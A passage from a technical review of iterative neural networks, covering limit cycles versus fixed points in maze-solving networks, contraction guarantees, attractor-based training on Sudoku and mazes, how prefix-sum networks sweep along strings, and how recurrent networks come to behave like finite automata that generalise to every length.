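Anil and colleagues' networks ended in limit cycles on some of the mazes they solved. One network with a score of 0.99 solved 99.98 percent of its mazes under plain repetition, although its residual never reached zero. The cycles were small, with successive states on 25×25 mazes differing by about 1.5 percent of the state's overall size.

Knutson and colleagues measured how common such behaviour is in two released networks, each with 0.78 million weights. DT-Net is a maze network that uses the DT-Recall design and was trained with the progressive loss. PI-Net is an equilibrium network from Anil and colleagues, trained with starting states that were half zeros and half random noise and a varying number of solver steps. Both were trained only on 9×9 mazes.

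The researchers ran each network for 3,000 iterations on 100 mazes of each size, then recorded the next 400 states. A single DT-Net state for a 59×59 maze contains about two million numbers, so they used topological data analysis to describe the shape of its path without plotting it. This method places a small ball around each recorded state and grows all the balls at once, merging those that overlap into one piece. It counts the separate pieces and the loops that surround a hole, counting only those that persist over a wide range of ball sizes. The two counts are called Betti numbers.

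A fixed point gives one piece and no hole. In what Knutson and colleagues call a two-point cycle, the network alternates between two states, which gives two pieces and no hole. In what they call a two-loop cycle, it jumps back and forth between two closed loops while also moving around them, which gives two pieces with a hole in each. The table gives the number of mazes, out of 100, on which DT-Net ended in each way.

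| Long-run behaviour | 9×9 | 19×19 | 29×29 | 39×39 | 49×49 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-point cycle | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Two-loop cycle | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2022 claim of convergence to a fixed point was wrong for this network on most mazes. The network reached fixed points on only 15 mazes, all of the training size. In a two-point cycle, the residual levels off at the distance between the two states, so a program that waits for it to fall below some small value would never stop.

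Despite the cycles, DT-Net solved every maze in a separate accuracy test after 3,000 iterations, and more iterations never lowered its accuracy. The test had 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9×9 to 99×99. Every maze started at a dead end, as in training, and the network does worse on other starts. The practical part of the 2022 claim, that the network can run without a stopping rule, was therefore true for these mazes.

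A two-point cycle is also similar to a fixed point. If the step turns state a into state b and b back into a, then two steps leave a unchanged, so every second iteration gives the same state. The answer stays correct as long as the output layers turn both a and b into the right labels.

PI-Net, by contrast, reached a fixed point on every maze in the analysis, but its accuracy fell on mazes larger than 59×59. Running it for 3,000 iterations instead of 1,000 changed nothing, as one would expect if it had already settled on wrong answers.

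A fixed point is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for solving large mazes, since DT-Net succeeded without one and PI-Net failed on some mazes despite reaching one. Success requires only that the state eventually stays among those that the output layers turn into the right answer. Knutson and colleagues also report no correlation between long-run behaviour and accuracy, but they could hardly have found one within either network, because DT-Net made no errors on these mazes and PI-Net always reached a fixed point. Their evidence is a contrast between two networks, which is enough to refute a general rule but not to show that settling makes no difference.

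That contrast also involves two different solvers, since Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net by plain repetition and PI-Net with Broyden's method, which searches for fixed points. Anil and colleagues had seen the same network enter a cycle under plain repetition on some mazes where Broyden's method found a fixed point. PI-Net's perfect record may therefore be partly due to its solver. Its accuracy certainly is, because Knutson and colleagues report in an appendix that PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze when the solver's memory limit was 40, apparently the original setting. They raised the limit to 1,000 for their tests.

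### Making the step settle

DT-L, the rescaled network with which Bear and colleagues stopped the state from growing, is also meant to settle by design. For any two states φ and ψ and the same problem x, the repeated step should satisfy

‖r([φ, x]) − r([ψ, x])‖ ≤ K‖φ − ψ‖, with K below 1,

where the double bars mean distance. A step with this property is a contraction, because it brings any two states closer together.

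In a theorem published in 1922, Stefan Banach showed that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeating it approaches that point from every starting state. Each movement of the state is at most K times as long as the one before. If the current residual is ρ, all the remaining movement adds up to at most ρ(1 + K + K² + …) = ρ/(1 − K), so the state must approach a limit. There cannot be two fixed points, because a step would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are.

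A contraction therefore cannot cycle and is always path independent. The residual ρ also supports a sound stopping rule, because the distance to the fixed point is at most ρ/(1 − K), or 100 times the residual when K = 0.99.

To obtain a contraction, Bear and colleagues limit how much each part of the block can stretch its input. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can do so. They use spectral normalisation, which divides the layer's weights by slightly more than this norm, to bring the factor below 1. The factors of successive layers multiply, so a chain of such layers also has a factor below 1. Recall does not increase the factor, because it adds the same numbers to both states and these cancel in the difference. An ordinary skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which can give a factor of up to 1 + K. DT-L instead takes a weighted average of the two, whose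 factor cannot exceed 1.

Bear and colleagues call their K approximate, and the guarantee may be weaker than the theorem suggests. They measured DT-Recall's spectral norms on the table of filter weights rather than on the full layer, which applies the filter at every position. The full layer's norm can be larger. For example, a filter with three weights of 1/√3 has a norm of 1 by the first measure, but applying it along a long string of equal numbers multiplies them by about 1.73. If DT-L's normalisation uses the same measure, its step is not strictly guaranteed to be a contraction.

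The constraint made narrow networks far more reliable on long prefix sums, but a network can settle on a single end state that isn't a good answer. Bear and colleagues also adapted DT-L to the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They trained it on 15 cities and tested it on 30, with random distances that were the same in both directions. On 15 cities its trips averaged 3.99 in length, compared with 7.5 for random trips and 2.85 for always going to the nearest unvisited city. On 30 cities the figures were 6.02, 15.0 and 3.50. What the network learned carried over to twice as many cities, but it fell further behind the nearest-city rule.

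### What a contraction costs

A contraction shrinks old errors, but it also weakens the effect of distant inputs, which prefix sums depend on. The amount of weakening follows from the definition of a contraction.

Let x and x′ be two strings that differ only in their first bit, and let φ* and φ′* be the states on which the network settles for x and x′. If the network runs on x′ starting from φ*, the changed bit affects nearby cells first, so the last cell keeps its value from φ* for some number of iterations, n. Each iteration multiplies the distance between the whole state and φ′* by at most K. After n iterations, that distance is at most Kⁿ·D, where D is the distance between φ* and φ′*. The last cell is part of the state and still has its old value, so its old and new settled values can differ by at most Kⁿ·D.

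D does not grow with the length of the string. If changing one bit alters the result of a single iteration by at most c, then D is at most c/(1 − K). But n does grow with length, so the effect of the first bit on the last cell shrinks at least as fast as Kⁿ. With n = 128, Kⁿ is about 0.28 for K = 0.99 and about 0.0000014 for K = 0.9.

But flipping the first bit must flip the last output bit, however long the string is, so on longer strings the output layers have to turn smaller differences into opposite labels. Exact arithmetic would still allow this, because the label depends only on which score is higher. Computers round numbers, though, and the 32-bit format common in neural networks keeps about seven significant digits. At K = 0.99, the factor falls below one part in ten million after about 1,600 iterations, enough to cross 8,000 cells at five cells per iteration. At K = 0.9, this happens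 after about 150 iterations, or 750 cells. These limits are rough because the format stores numbers near zero more finely. But for any fixed K below 1, the signal eventually becomes too weak to use, so guaranteeing that the network settles this way limits the size of the problems it can solve.

Bear and colleagues kept K close to 1 for a related reason. They expected fast convergence to leave too little time for information from distant cells to accumulate. This fits one of their comparisons, in which a version of DT-L that converged faster did worse on 512-bit strings. The first bit of a 512-bit string needs only about 100 iterations to reach the last cell, so DT-L's good results do not conflict with the limit.

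Contraction weakens the influence of distant inputs, but a repeated step can settle on an answer without being a contraction. One such rule sets each cell to the sum, modulo 2, of its own input bit and the current value of its left neighbour, with 0 to the left of the first cell. The first cell is right after one iteration, the first two after two, and all n cells after n. The rule reaches the same fixed point from any starting state, and the first bit affects the last cell at full strength. It is not a contraction, because an error in one cell moves to the next without getting smaller until it leaves the string. A network could learn something similar, but Banach's theorem would not guarantee that it settles.

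### Attractors and harder puzzles

In *Equilibrium Reasoners* (ICML 2026), Huang, Geng and Kolter propose a weaker condition than contraction, based on attractors. An attractor is a state or small set of states, such as a fixed point or a small cycle, that nearby states move towards. One problem can have several. They hypothesise that extra iterations help when training has produced attractors that correspond to correct solutions and are easy to reach. A network can fail because it has no correct attractor, because wrong attractors compete with the correct one, or because few starting states lead to the correct one.

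Huang and colleagues tested this on difficult 9×9 Sudoku puzzles and on 30×30 mazes with a single route. An ordinary network with 42 separate blocks solved 2.6 percent of new Sudoku puzzles, although it had fitted 94 percent of its training examples. Replacing the 42 blocks with two blocks applied 21 times each raised the share of new puzzles solved to 32.6 percent. More iterations and several changes in training raised it to 84.8 percent, and they used that network as their baseline.

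To make the correct attractors easier to reach, they then started training runs from random states and added a little noise at every iteration. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved. A restart is a separate run from another random state.

| Training and test run | Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 16 iterations | 84.8 | 44.9 |
| Random starting states, 16 iterations | 86.0 | 68.6 |
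| Random starting states and noise, 16 iterations | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| The same network, 64 iterations | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| The same network, 64 iterations, 128 restarts | 99.8 | 93.0 |

The changes in training mattered most on mazes. They also made the results there depend much less on the starting state, and a measure of that dependence fell from 28.6 to 1.3 percent. This agrees with what Anil and colleagues found when they trained from mixed starting states.

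Longer runs and more restarts lowered both the residual and the error rate. This alone is weak evidence that convergence produces correct answers, because extra computation could improve each separately. A better test compares runs of equal length on the same puzzle. Huang and colleagues found that, for their improved networks on Sudoku, choosing the answer from the restart with the smallest residual over its last few iterations worked at least as well as taking a majority vote among the restarts. For the baseline network, choosing by residual could do worse than the vote, because some runs had settled firmly on wrong answers.

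A small residual is therefore evidence of a right answer only if the network's attractors are mostly correct. Huang and colleagues derive conditions under which it would be proof: the step is a contraction near the fixed point, the fixed point gives the right answer, and the right labels lead by a clear margin. But a user with a new problem does not know whether the fixed point gives the right answer, so the residual cannot certify the answer.

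Stopping early can save time even when a longer run would not change the answer. *Equilibrium Reasoners* reports that simple puzzles converge within one to five iterations, while the hardest need far more. On a sample of 2,048 Sudoku puzzles, a single run of 1,024 iterations solved 96.1 percent. With a learned stopping rule, the network averaged 59 iterations and solved 95.3 percent.

As with the chess puzzles, these experiments test harder problems, not larger ones. Every Sudoku grid has 81 cells and every maze measures 30×30, in both training and testing. A hard puzzle may need many more iterations than an easy one, but information has to travel the same distances and the same number of cells have to agree. A procedure that works only for one grid size could therefore pass these tests. The main Sudoku network could not take a larger grid as input, because it has separate weights for each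 of the 81 positions.

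## What prefix-sum networks do at each step

Prefix sums are useful for studying what the repeated step does, because computer scientists already know efficient algorithms for computing them. In two of these algorithms, the number of steps grows at very different rates as the string gets longer.

### The sweep and the tree

The left-to-right sweep is the programmer's short loop, which adds each input bit in turn to a running answer:

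y_i = (y_{i−1} + x_i) mod 2.

On the string 10110100, the running answer is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. A string of n bits takes n − 1 additions, and each needs the result of the one before.

The tree method takes fewer steps if many additions can happen at once. Richard Ladner and Michael Fischer analysed it in *Parallel Prefix Computation* (1980). It works because grouping does not affect a sum: (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). A computer can therefore add up separate stretches of the string before it knows the total of everything to their left. For eight bits, a simple version has three rounds, with all sums modulo 2:

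1. In each pair of cells, add the left value to the right one.
2. In each group of four, add the last value of the left pair to both values of the right pair.
3. Add the value in cell 4 to all the values in cells 5 to 8.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree, round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree, round 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
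| Tree, round 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep, 3 additions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep, 7 additions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tree performs 12 additions and the sweep performs seven, but the tree finishes in three rounds. Doubling the string's length adds one round to the tree but doubles the sweep's work. For a 512-bit string, the tree takes nine rounds, while the sweep takes 511 successive additions.

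### Why local filters cannot use the fast method

In its last round on 512 bits, the tree has to move the value in cell 256 to cell 512 in a single step. The DT-Recall networks of Bansal and colleagues use three-cell filters, so information moves only one cell per layer. Each iteration runs a block of five layers, and there are four more layers outside the block, so information can move at most 5m + 4 cells in m iterations. The last output bit depends on the first input bit, 511 cells away, so a 512-bit string takes at least 102 iterations.

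This bound applies to every correct procedure, including the tree. Over its nine rounds, the tree has to move values across 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 cells, as far as the sweep does, so it loses its advantage when filters are local. It would also be awkward to learn, because what each cell has to do depends on its position in its group, while a convolution applies the same filter everywhere.

Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore expected the number of iterations to grow in proportion to input length. They left open whether a different design could learn a method that scales with the square root or logarithm of the length. Transformers are an obvious candidate because a single layer can combine information from any distance. *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning and Natural Language Length Extrapolation* (2023) describes a transformer that merges the results of neighbouring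 chunks and finds the parity of T bits in at most log₂ T layers.

### The order in which the output settles

Schwarzschild and colleagues plotted the output of their 2021 networks after every iteration to see how the networks reached an answer. They trained a network with 10 iterations on 32-bit strings, then ran it for 11 iterations on 40-bit strings. The plots show the network's confidence, at each position, that the output bit was a 1. The output settled progressively from the start of the string to the end, with the last bits settling only at the final iteration. They called this "remarkably similar to a naive algorithm" that goes through the string in order.

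However, the network's limited reach alone forces much of that order. The 2021 design has four layers per iteration, so after m iterations its reach is 4m + 4 cells. Under any procedure, it cannot reliably get output bit 40 right before iteration 9, and this network took 11. Early bits can be right sooner because they depend on only a few inputs. The plots rule out a network that produces all its answers at the end, but many local procedures other than a sweep would also settle the early bits first.

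### What a flipped bit reveals

The 2022 bit-flip test is more informative. DT-Recall networks' recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit moved later in the string. This suggests that the network keeps the part of its answer before the flipped bit and corrects only what follows, as a sweep would. If it started over, recovery would take equally long wherever the flip occurred.

Flipping an earlier bit changes more of the output bits, and that bit is also farther from the end of the string, so single flips cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of the number of errors. Flipping two bits at once could, because the two changes cancel and the correct output stays the same from the second flipped bit onward. If the network corrects its output in a sweep along the string, it would still make that part wrong and then right again, as the second correction followed the first. Bansal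 and colleagues report only single flips.

### How fast the networks move along the string

Dividing bits by iterations in Bansal and colleagues' results gives a rough speed, which they do not calculate themselves. For each type of network, they list the peak iteration, at which average accuracy was highest. The last column below shows the 464 extra bits in the longer strings divided by the extra iterations, which removes any fixed start-up time.

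| Network | Peak, 48 bits | Peak, 512 bits | Bits per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT-Recall | 46 | 466 | 1.1 |
| DT-Recall, progressive loss | 26 | 237 | 2.2 |
| Fastest that reach allows | 9 | 102 | 5.0 |

The longer strings have 10.7 times as many bits, and the networks took 10.1 and 9.1 times as many iterations. A tree would have needed only three more rounds. The networks took two to five times as many iterations as their reach required, so limited reach alone does not explain their speed.

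The number of iterations allowed in training probably determines the speed. Covering 32 bits in 30 iterations requires 1.07 bits per iteration, which is almost exactly the speed of DT-Recall without the progressive loss.

The progressive loss measures the answer before iteration 30 in 87 percent of training batches, too early for a network advancing 1.07 bits per iteration to have finished. A network advancing two bits per iteration would finish at iteration 16, and the loss measures the answer before then in only 16 percent of batches. Recall had little effect on speed. On 48 bits, the networks without it peaked at 42 iterations with the ordinary loss and 27 with the progressive loss.

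The 2021 networks fit the same explanation. In training, they had only 10 iterations to process 32 bits, and the network shown in the plots covered 40 bits in 11 iterations, or about 3.6 bits per iteration.

Peak iteration is only a proxy for the time a network needs to solve a string. Average accuracy peaks when the slowest strings are done, and once it has levelled off, small fluctuations can determine where the peak falls. Bansal and colleagues write that the networks with recall and the progressive loss solved more than 97 percent of 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations, which would mean about 2.6 bits per iteration. The flip test also suggests that the slower networks may be faster than 1.1 bits per iteration. At that speed, a correction starting at the first of 48 bits would take more than 40 iterations, but the plot in Schwarzschild's thesis marks average recovery times only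 up to 30.

The simplest explanation of all these results is still that the networks sweep from left to right at a speed set by training, but the evidence comes from different networks. The plots of settling bits come from the 2021 design, which failed on long strings, while the flip test and the speeds come from the 2022 design.

### How a network could store the running parity

None of these experiments shows how the network stores the running parity or passes it from cell to cell. It is possible to write down weights that would do it. Suppose that each cell holds its input bit x and two further numbers, p and q, whose sum is the running parity. One layer can then compute

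p_i = max(0, p_{i−1} + q_{i−1} − x_i),
q_i = max(0, x_i − p_{i−1} − q_{i−1}).

If the old parity and the new bit are equal, p_i and q_i are both 0, and if they differ, one of the two is 1, so p_i + q_i is the new running parity. The calculation uses only the cell and its left neighbour, so it fits within a three-cell filter, and further weights could cancel the skip connections. It advances one bit per layer, which would be five bits per DT-Recall iteration.

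The trained networks, which hold 400 numbers at each cell, may do something quite different. Nobody seems to have published an account of which of those numbers carry the parity and which weights update it. Schwarzschild's thesis left the question of which algorithms such networks learn to future work, and Bear and colleagues still listed it as open in 2024.

A direct test would be to find the numbers that seem to hold the parity at the edge of the settled part, change them to represent the opposite parity, and continue the run. If the network is sweeping, the output bits that follow should flip, at least until recall corrects them. The strings a network gets wrong could also help show whether it is sweeping. A sweep that makes one lasting mistake gets every later bit wrong until it makes another, so its errors should form long unbroken runs. You can't check this from the published accuracy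 figures, because they count only whole strings.

### What researchers have found in other networks

Researchers have looked more closely inside other networks trained on parity and similar problems. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) extracted the sweep as a short program, but from a network that is given the bits one at a time and in order. A network that sees the whole string at once and has no limit on reach could use either method.

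In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Alex Graves gave a network whole strings of bits and let it take a variable number of steps before giving the parity. Without the extra steps, its average error was almost 40 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Graves speculated that the extra steps let the network find the parities of larger and larger chunks and then combine them, but he did not show that it did.

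Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found stronger evidence of a tree in transformers. Their networks had to track the order of three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. Prefix sums are the same problem with two objects, where a 1 swaps them and a 0 leaves them in place. If a network uses a sweep, each further layer should make the correct order available at a fixed number of additional positions in the sequence, whereas with a tree the total number of such positions should double with each layer.

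To test this, Li and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the current order from the network's internal numbers. They also replaced some of those numbers with ones from a run on a different sequence and checked whether the answer changed. The results of both tests fitted the doubling pattern, and neither gave evidence of a step-by-step sweep. Some networks also used a shortcut in their early layers, where they computed whether the whole sequence amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, apparently by attending to the odd rearrangements all at once. They then used a tree-like process to find the rest of the answer.

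These transformers were accurate up to about their training length and then failed abruptly, so a network can contain a recognisable procedure and still fail on larger problems. The transformers also learned to solve the problem without a sweep, so the local filters of the DT networks are a likely reason that those networks learned one.

Looped transformers are closer to the DT networks because they repeat one block. *Inside the Loop* (2026) proposes testing them on a task that involves following a chain of links. If the network runs an iterative algorithm, each iteration should follow a fixed number of further links. The prefix-sum networks work at nearly constant speeds, so they meet a similar standard, though only in their outputs. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) found that looped transformers stayed uncertain about the parity of longer strings for more iterations, but either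 a sweep or a tree would produce that result.

Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) come closest to a circuit-level account in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*. They trained a looped transformer to give the parity of n bits after n iterations, starting with two bits and gradually increasing to 21. It then got every 40-bit test string right. Like DT-Recall, it received the input again at every iteration.

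On the alternating string 0101…, the internal state at the answer position cycled through four groups of similar states. A sweep that reads one bit per iteration would produce such a cycle, because the current bit and running parity repeat the sequence (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0). But a counter that restarts every four iterations would also produce it and give the right answer, because the parity of an alternating string depends only on its length.

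Kaissis and colleagues then replaced the output layer with a table that assigned a parity to each of the four groups. They built the table from alternating strings, and it was right on all the other alternating strings they tried. On the ordinary 40-bit test strings, it was right about 93 percent of the time, while a count of iterations would do no better than chance. The four groups therefore carry most of the information about parity, but the network's own output layer was always right, so it must use other information too.

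Part of this step-by-step behaviour may come from the training schedule, which gives the network exactly one iteration per bit. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) uses the same schedule and points out that it sets no target for the partial parity at intermediate iterations. The network could therefore do the work in another order, as long as it has the answer at iteration n. Kaissis and colleagues changed how they read the state but not the state itself, so their test shows that the parity is present but not how each iteration incorporates the next bit.

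## How training on short strings can give a rule for every length

Training on strings of up to ten bits does not penalise mistakes on longer strings. A network that gives the right parity for up to ten bits and answers 0 for everything longer has a training loss of zero, as does a network that is right at every length. Many other rules fit the same examples. Some trained networks nevertheless follow the rule that holds at every length, so something in the training process must favour it.

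The most detailed explanation comes from *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* by van Rossem and Saxe (2025), who studied a simpler kind of network than the ones for prefix sums and mazes. It reads one bit at a time and updates a state of fixed size:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), y_t = g(h_t).

Here x_t is the t-th bit, h_t is the state after that bit, stored as a list of numbers, and y_t is the parity so far. The function f has the same weights at every step. This network receives the bits in order and must work from left to right, so training determines only how it uses the state.

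### Finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It begins in one of them, each symbol it reads determines the next state, and each state has an output. The smallest automaton for parity has two states and begins in "even":

| State | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | 1 |

On the string 1011, the machine moves to odd, stays there, moves to even and ends in odd, so it outputs 1. Longer strings use the same four transitions, so the table covers every length.

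A network's state can take an enormous number of values, but the network may still behave like a small automaton. If two strings leave the network in exactly the same state, it will give the same answers whatever bits follow, so both strings correspond to a single state of an automaton. To extract the automaton, researchers run the network on many strings, record the state after each one, treat nearly identical states as one, and note which state each possible next bit leads to. If every transition leads to a state already recorded, the automaton is complete and describes the network's behaviour on strings of any length.

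Researchers have extracted automata from recurrent networks since at least the early 1990s, usually to find out what a trained network does. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, 2017) searched for strings on which the network and the extracted automaton disagreed. These strings sometimes showed that the network had learned a wrong pattern. Merrill and Tsilivis (*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, 2022) observed that networks kept compressing their states if training continued after they had learned the task perfectly.

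*Opening the AI black box* extracted the sweep by sorting the network's states into clusters, labeling the clusters with bits or whole numbers, and searching for short formulas that give the transitions. This method produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. It failed when the states were too noisy to sort, or when the network stored information as a continuous quantity. The paper proves that the extracted program for binary addition is correct for numbers of any length. The proof applies to the network itself only if the network's states stay in their clusters however long the input is.

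### From a tree to a finite machine

Van Rossem and Saxe used extraction to watch an automaton form during training. Their network had a state of 100 numbers and set negative values to zero at each step. They trained it from small random weights on all 2,046 strings of one to ten bits. They used no regularisation (training methods that favour simpler networks), so regularisation cannot explain the result. They counted two states as one if the distance between them was below 1 percent of the states' standard deviation.

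At first, the automaton had only a few states, with arbitrary outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string. Such a tree memorises the answers and has no branches for strings longer than ten bits. States began to merge at about the time the training loss reached zero, and kept merging until every transition led back to an existing state.

At that point, the loss on longer strings dropped suddenly at every length the researchers tracked, reaching zero even on strings of up to 10,000 bits, a thousand times the longest training string. If the network had been extending its range gradually, it would have improved on 11-bit strings before 50-bit ones. Merging should produce a simultaneous drop, because once no string leads to a new state, the network's answers are determined for all lengths.

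The merging was not a side effect of all the states shrinking towards one point, since the average distance between states rose throughout training.

The final automaton still had far more than two states, because many strings with the same parity led to different states. A standard procedure for removing redundant states reduced it to the two-state machine in the table. The network had therefore learned a machine that behaved the same as the two-state one but was larger than necessary.

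### Why training draws states together

Suppose two strings have the same parity, and the network answers correctly after one but not the other. If training moves the second string's state towards the first string's state, the second answer also moves towards the right one, because g is continuous (nearby states give nearby outputs). Merging the states can therefore lower the loss quickly, even though the loss does not directly reward merging.

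Training could also correct the answer by changing the output function and leaving the states apart. To find out when the states merge instead, van Rossem and Saxe modelled two nearby states and let training adjust the states and the outputs freely. In their model, the states merge if two conditions hold. The right answers must be the same after every continuation in the training data, where a continuation is a string of further bits added to both strings. In addition,

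C < N·G^(n−m).

- N is the number of continuations in the training data.
- G is the average factor by which one step changes the distance between two states at the start of training. Small starting weights make it less than 1.
- n is the length of the shortest continuation. It is 0 here, because the network also has to answer immediately after each string.
- m is the length of the shorter of the two strings.
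- C is a constant that depends on the network's design and whose value is unknown.

The inequality compares how far apart the states begin with how strongly the outputs depend on them. The initial distance between the states after m steps is roughly proportional to G^m, so the states of longer strings begin closer together. The effect of the states on an output n steps later is roughly proportional to G^n. All N continuations act on the same two states, so a larger N favours moving the states over adjusting each output separately.

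With n = 0, the right-hand side is N/G^m, which favours longer strings. Each extra bit roughly halves N, the number of continuations in the data, but this matters less when G is small. A rough calculation from the starting weights puts G at about 0.1 or below in the main experiment, so each extra bit multiplies 1/G^m by about ten or more. In the experiment, states began to merge only above a certain string length, which explains why short strings kept redundant states. Even above that length, some pairs stayed apart, possibly because their states never came close enough to interact.

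Van Rossem and Saxe report that all 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every possible future output. For parity, this is weaker evidence than it seems. Two strings of opposite parity need different outputs immediately, so a network that fits its training data cannot give them the same state. Merging also appears to have been incomplete. The training strings form about 1.05 million pairs with equal parity, so if the count comes from a single network, only about one in ten of those pairs merged.

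The model can also explain why the tree forms before the mergers. The network applies f ten times to read a ten-bit string but only twice to read a two-bit string, so a small change to the weights of f tends to move the longer string's state further. Two states moving toward the same point can therefore separate at first, because one moves faster. In the experiment, pairs were more likely to separate before merging if their strings differed greatly in length.

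### A sharp boundary

The inequality predicts that mergers need enough training data and small enough starting weights. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both and tested the trained networks on 100-bit strings. Accuracy jumped sharply from 50 percent, which is chance, to 100 percent as the amount of data increased and the starting weights got smaller. All the networks had fitted their training data. The theory predicts the direction of this change but not where it occurs, because C is unknown.

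The same pattern appeared on tasks defined by randomly generated automata with one to seven states, and when the researchers replaced the function that sets negative numbers to zero with a smooth one. When they added a jump to the output function, which breaks the assumption of continuity, the results were noisier but similar. It may therefore be enough that moving two states closer usually brings their outputs closer.

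### How long the training strings have to be

Van Rossem and Saxe also state conditions that guarantee a network's automaton will agree with the task's automaton on every string. It is enough that the network's automaton is finite and fits the training data, and that the data contain all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton. Parity's automaton has two states, so the training data would need only the strings of one and two bits.

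Suppose a network gives the right parity for every training string, all of which have at most ten bits. It will be right at every length if each ten-bit string leaves it in exactly the same state as some shorter string. The two strings must have the same parity, because the network gives the same answer for both and is right on both. If the same bit is added to each, their parities still match and the network again ends in the same state for both. The shorter string still has at most ten bits, so that answer is right. The same argument applies to each further bit.

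This argument depends on the output revealing everything that matters about the state, which is not true of every task. Suppose a network must output "yes" if the number of ones in a string is a multiple of three, and "no" otherwise. The smallest automaton for this task has three states, so the guarantee requires training on all strings of up to three bits. The correct output for both 1 and 011 is "no", and the training data contain no longer string that begins with 011. The network could therefore give both strings the same state without making any training error. It would then output "no" for 0111, as it does for 11, although 0111 has three ones. Adding all four-bit strings to the training data would rule out this mistake, but the network could still make the same one with 0011.

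*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) gives a bound for an ideal learner that chooses the smallest automaton consistent with its data. If the task's automaton has c states, this learner needs all strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols, because any two different automata with at most c states disagree on some string within that length. The bound is also two bits for parity, but it is four symbols for a three-state task and twelve for a seven-state task. The redundant states show that a trained network does not choose the smallest automaton, so even training on all strings up to this length does not guarantee that it learns the right rule. The results on random automata suggest that training often avoids wrong mergers, but they do not prove that it always will.

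Enough data does not ensure success either. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, trained several kinds of network on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Simple recurrent networks scored 100 percent on parity but averaged 82 percent on a task that only requires remembering which of two possible symbols came first. The automaton for that task has three states, so strings of four symbols would be enough for the ideal learner. LSTMs, another type of recurrent network, scored 100 percent on the same task, so the failure came from the simple networks or their training, not from a lack of information.

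For other tasks, Pert and colleagues do trace errors to the data. In one task, the network must recognise correctly matched brackets nested at most six deep. Many of the combinations common in long strings were rare in the training strings, which had up to 40 symbols. Their own design, which combines neighbouring pieces of the string in a tree, scored 98.5 percent on longer strings and reached 100 percent when they raised the maximum training length to 60.

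A network can also learn a rule and then lose it. *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025) tested recurrent networks on rules about infinite sequences that a related kind of automaton can describe. The networks reached perfect accuracy on 85.2 percent of the tasks. On one of the remaining tasks, accuracy on 512-symbol sequences was 100 percent early in training and later fell to chance.

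### States that nearly coincide

The extraction method treats two close states as one, but the argument that the rule works for every length assumes the states are identical. A small difference between them might grow over thousands of steps and lead the network into states it never reached in training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes that recurrent networks fail on long inputs because they reach such states.

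Whether small differences grow or shrink depends on the step. Suppose the state is a single number h, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and reading a 1 replaces h with 1 − h. This rule is exactly right for parity, but it doesn't shrink errors. If h is 0.1 when it should be 0, the next 1 changes it to 0.9, and the 1 after that changes it back to 0.1. A different step could pull 0.1 towards 0 and 0.9 towards 1.

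Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that the problem affects affine steps in general. An affine step multiplies the state by weights and adds numbers, both of which depend only on the input. If some sequence of inputs returns every correct state exactly to itself, an affine network also preserves any error in the directions that separate those states. Errors from many steps can then add up until the states are no longer distinguishable. A nonlinear step can avoid this by pulling nearby states towards each correct state without pulling the correct states together.

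The researchers trained nonlinear and affine networks on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them on up to 1,000. The tasks were parity, adding numbers modulo six, and tracking the order of three objects. In the best of several training runs, both nonlinear designs kept at least 90 percent accuracy at 1,000 symbols on all three tasks. None of the 11 affine designs kept that accuracy beyond 400 symbols on the modulo-six task. When the researchers added noise to the states on the three-object task, the nonlinear networks reduced the resulting error by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps.

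On parity, however, seven of the affine designs also reached 1,000. As in the example with 1 − h, an uncorrected error changes sign with each 1 but doesn't grow, so the answer stays right as long as the error is small. Success on very long parity strings is therefore weak evidence that a network's states coincide or that it corrects errors.

Van Rossem and Saxe's network had a nonlinear step, and Chung and colleagues found that a network with the same nonlinear function could track three objects for 1,000 symbols. A rule can therefore hold for very long strings even if the network's states aren't identical, as long as the step keeps pulling nearby states back together. A nonlinear function makes this possible, but whether it happens depends on the weights that training finds.

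### Transformers and mazes

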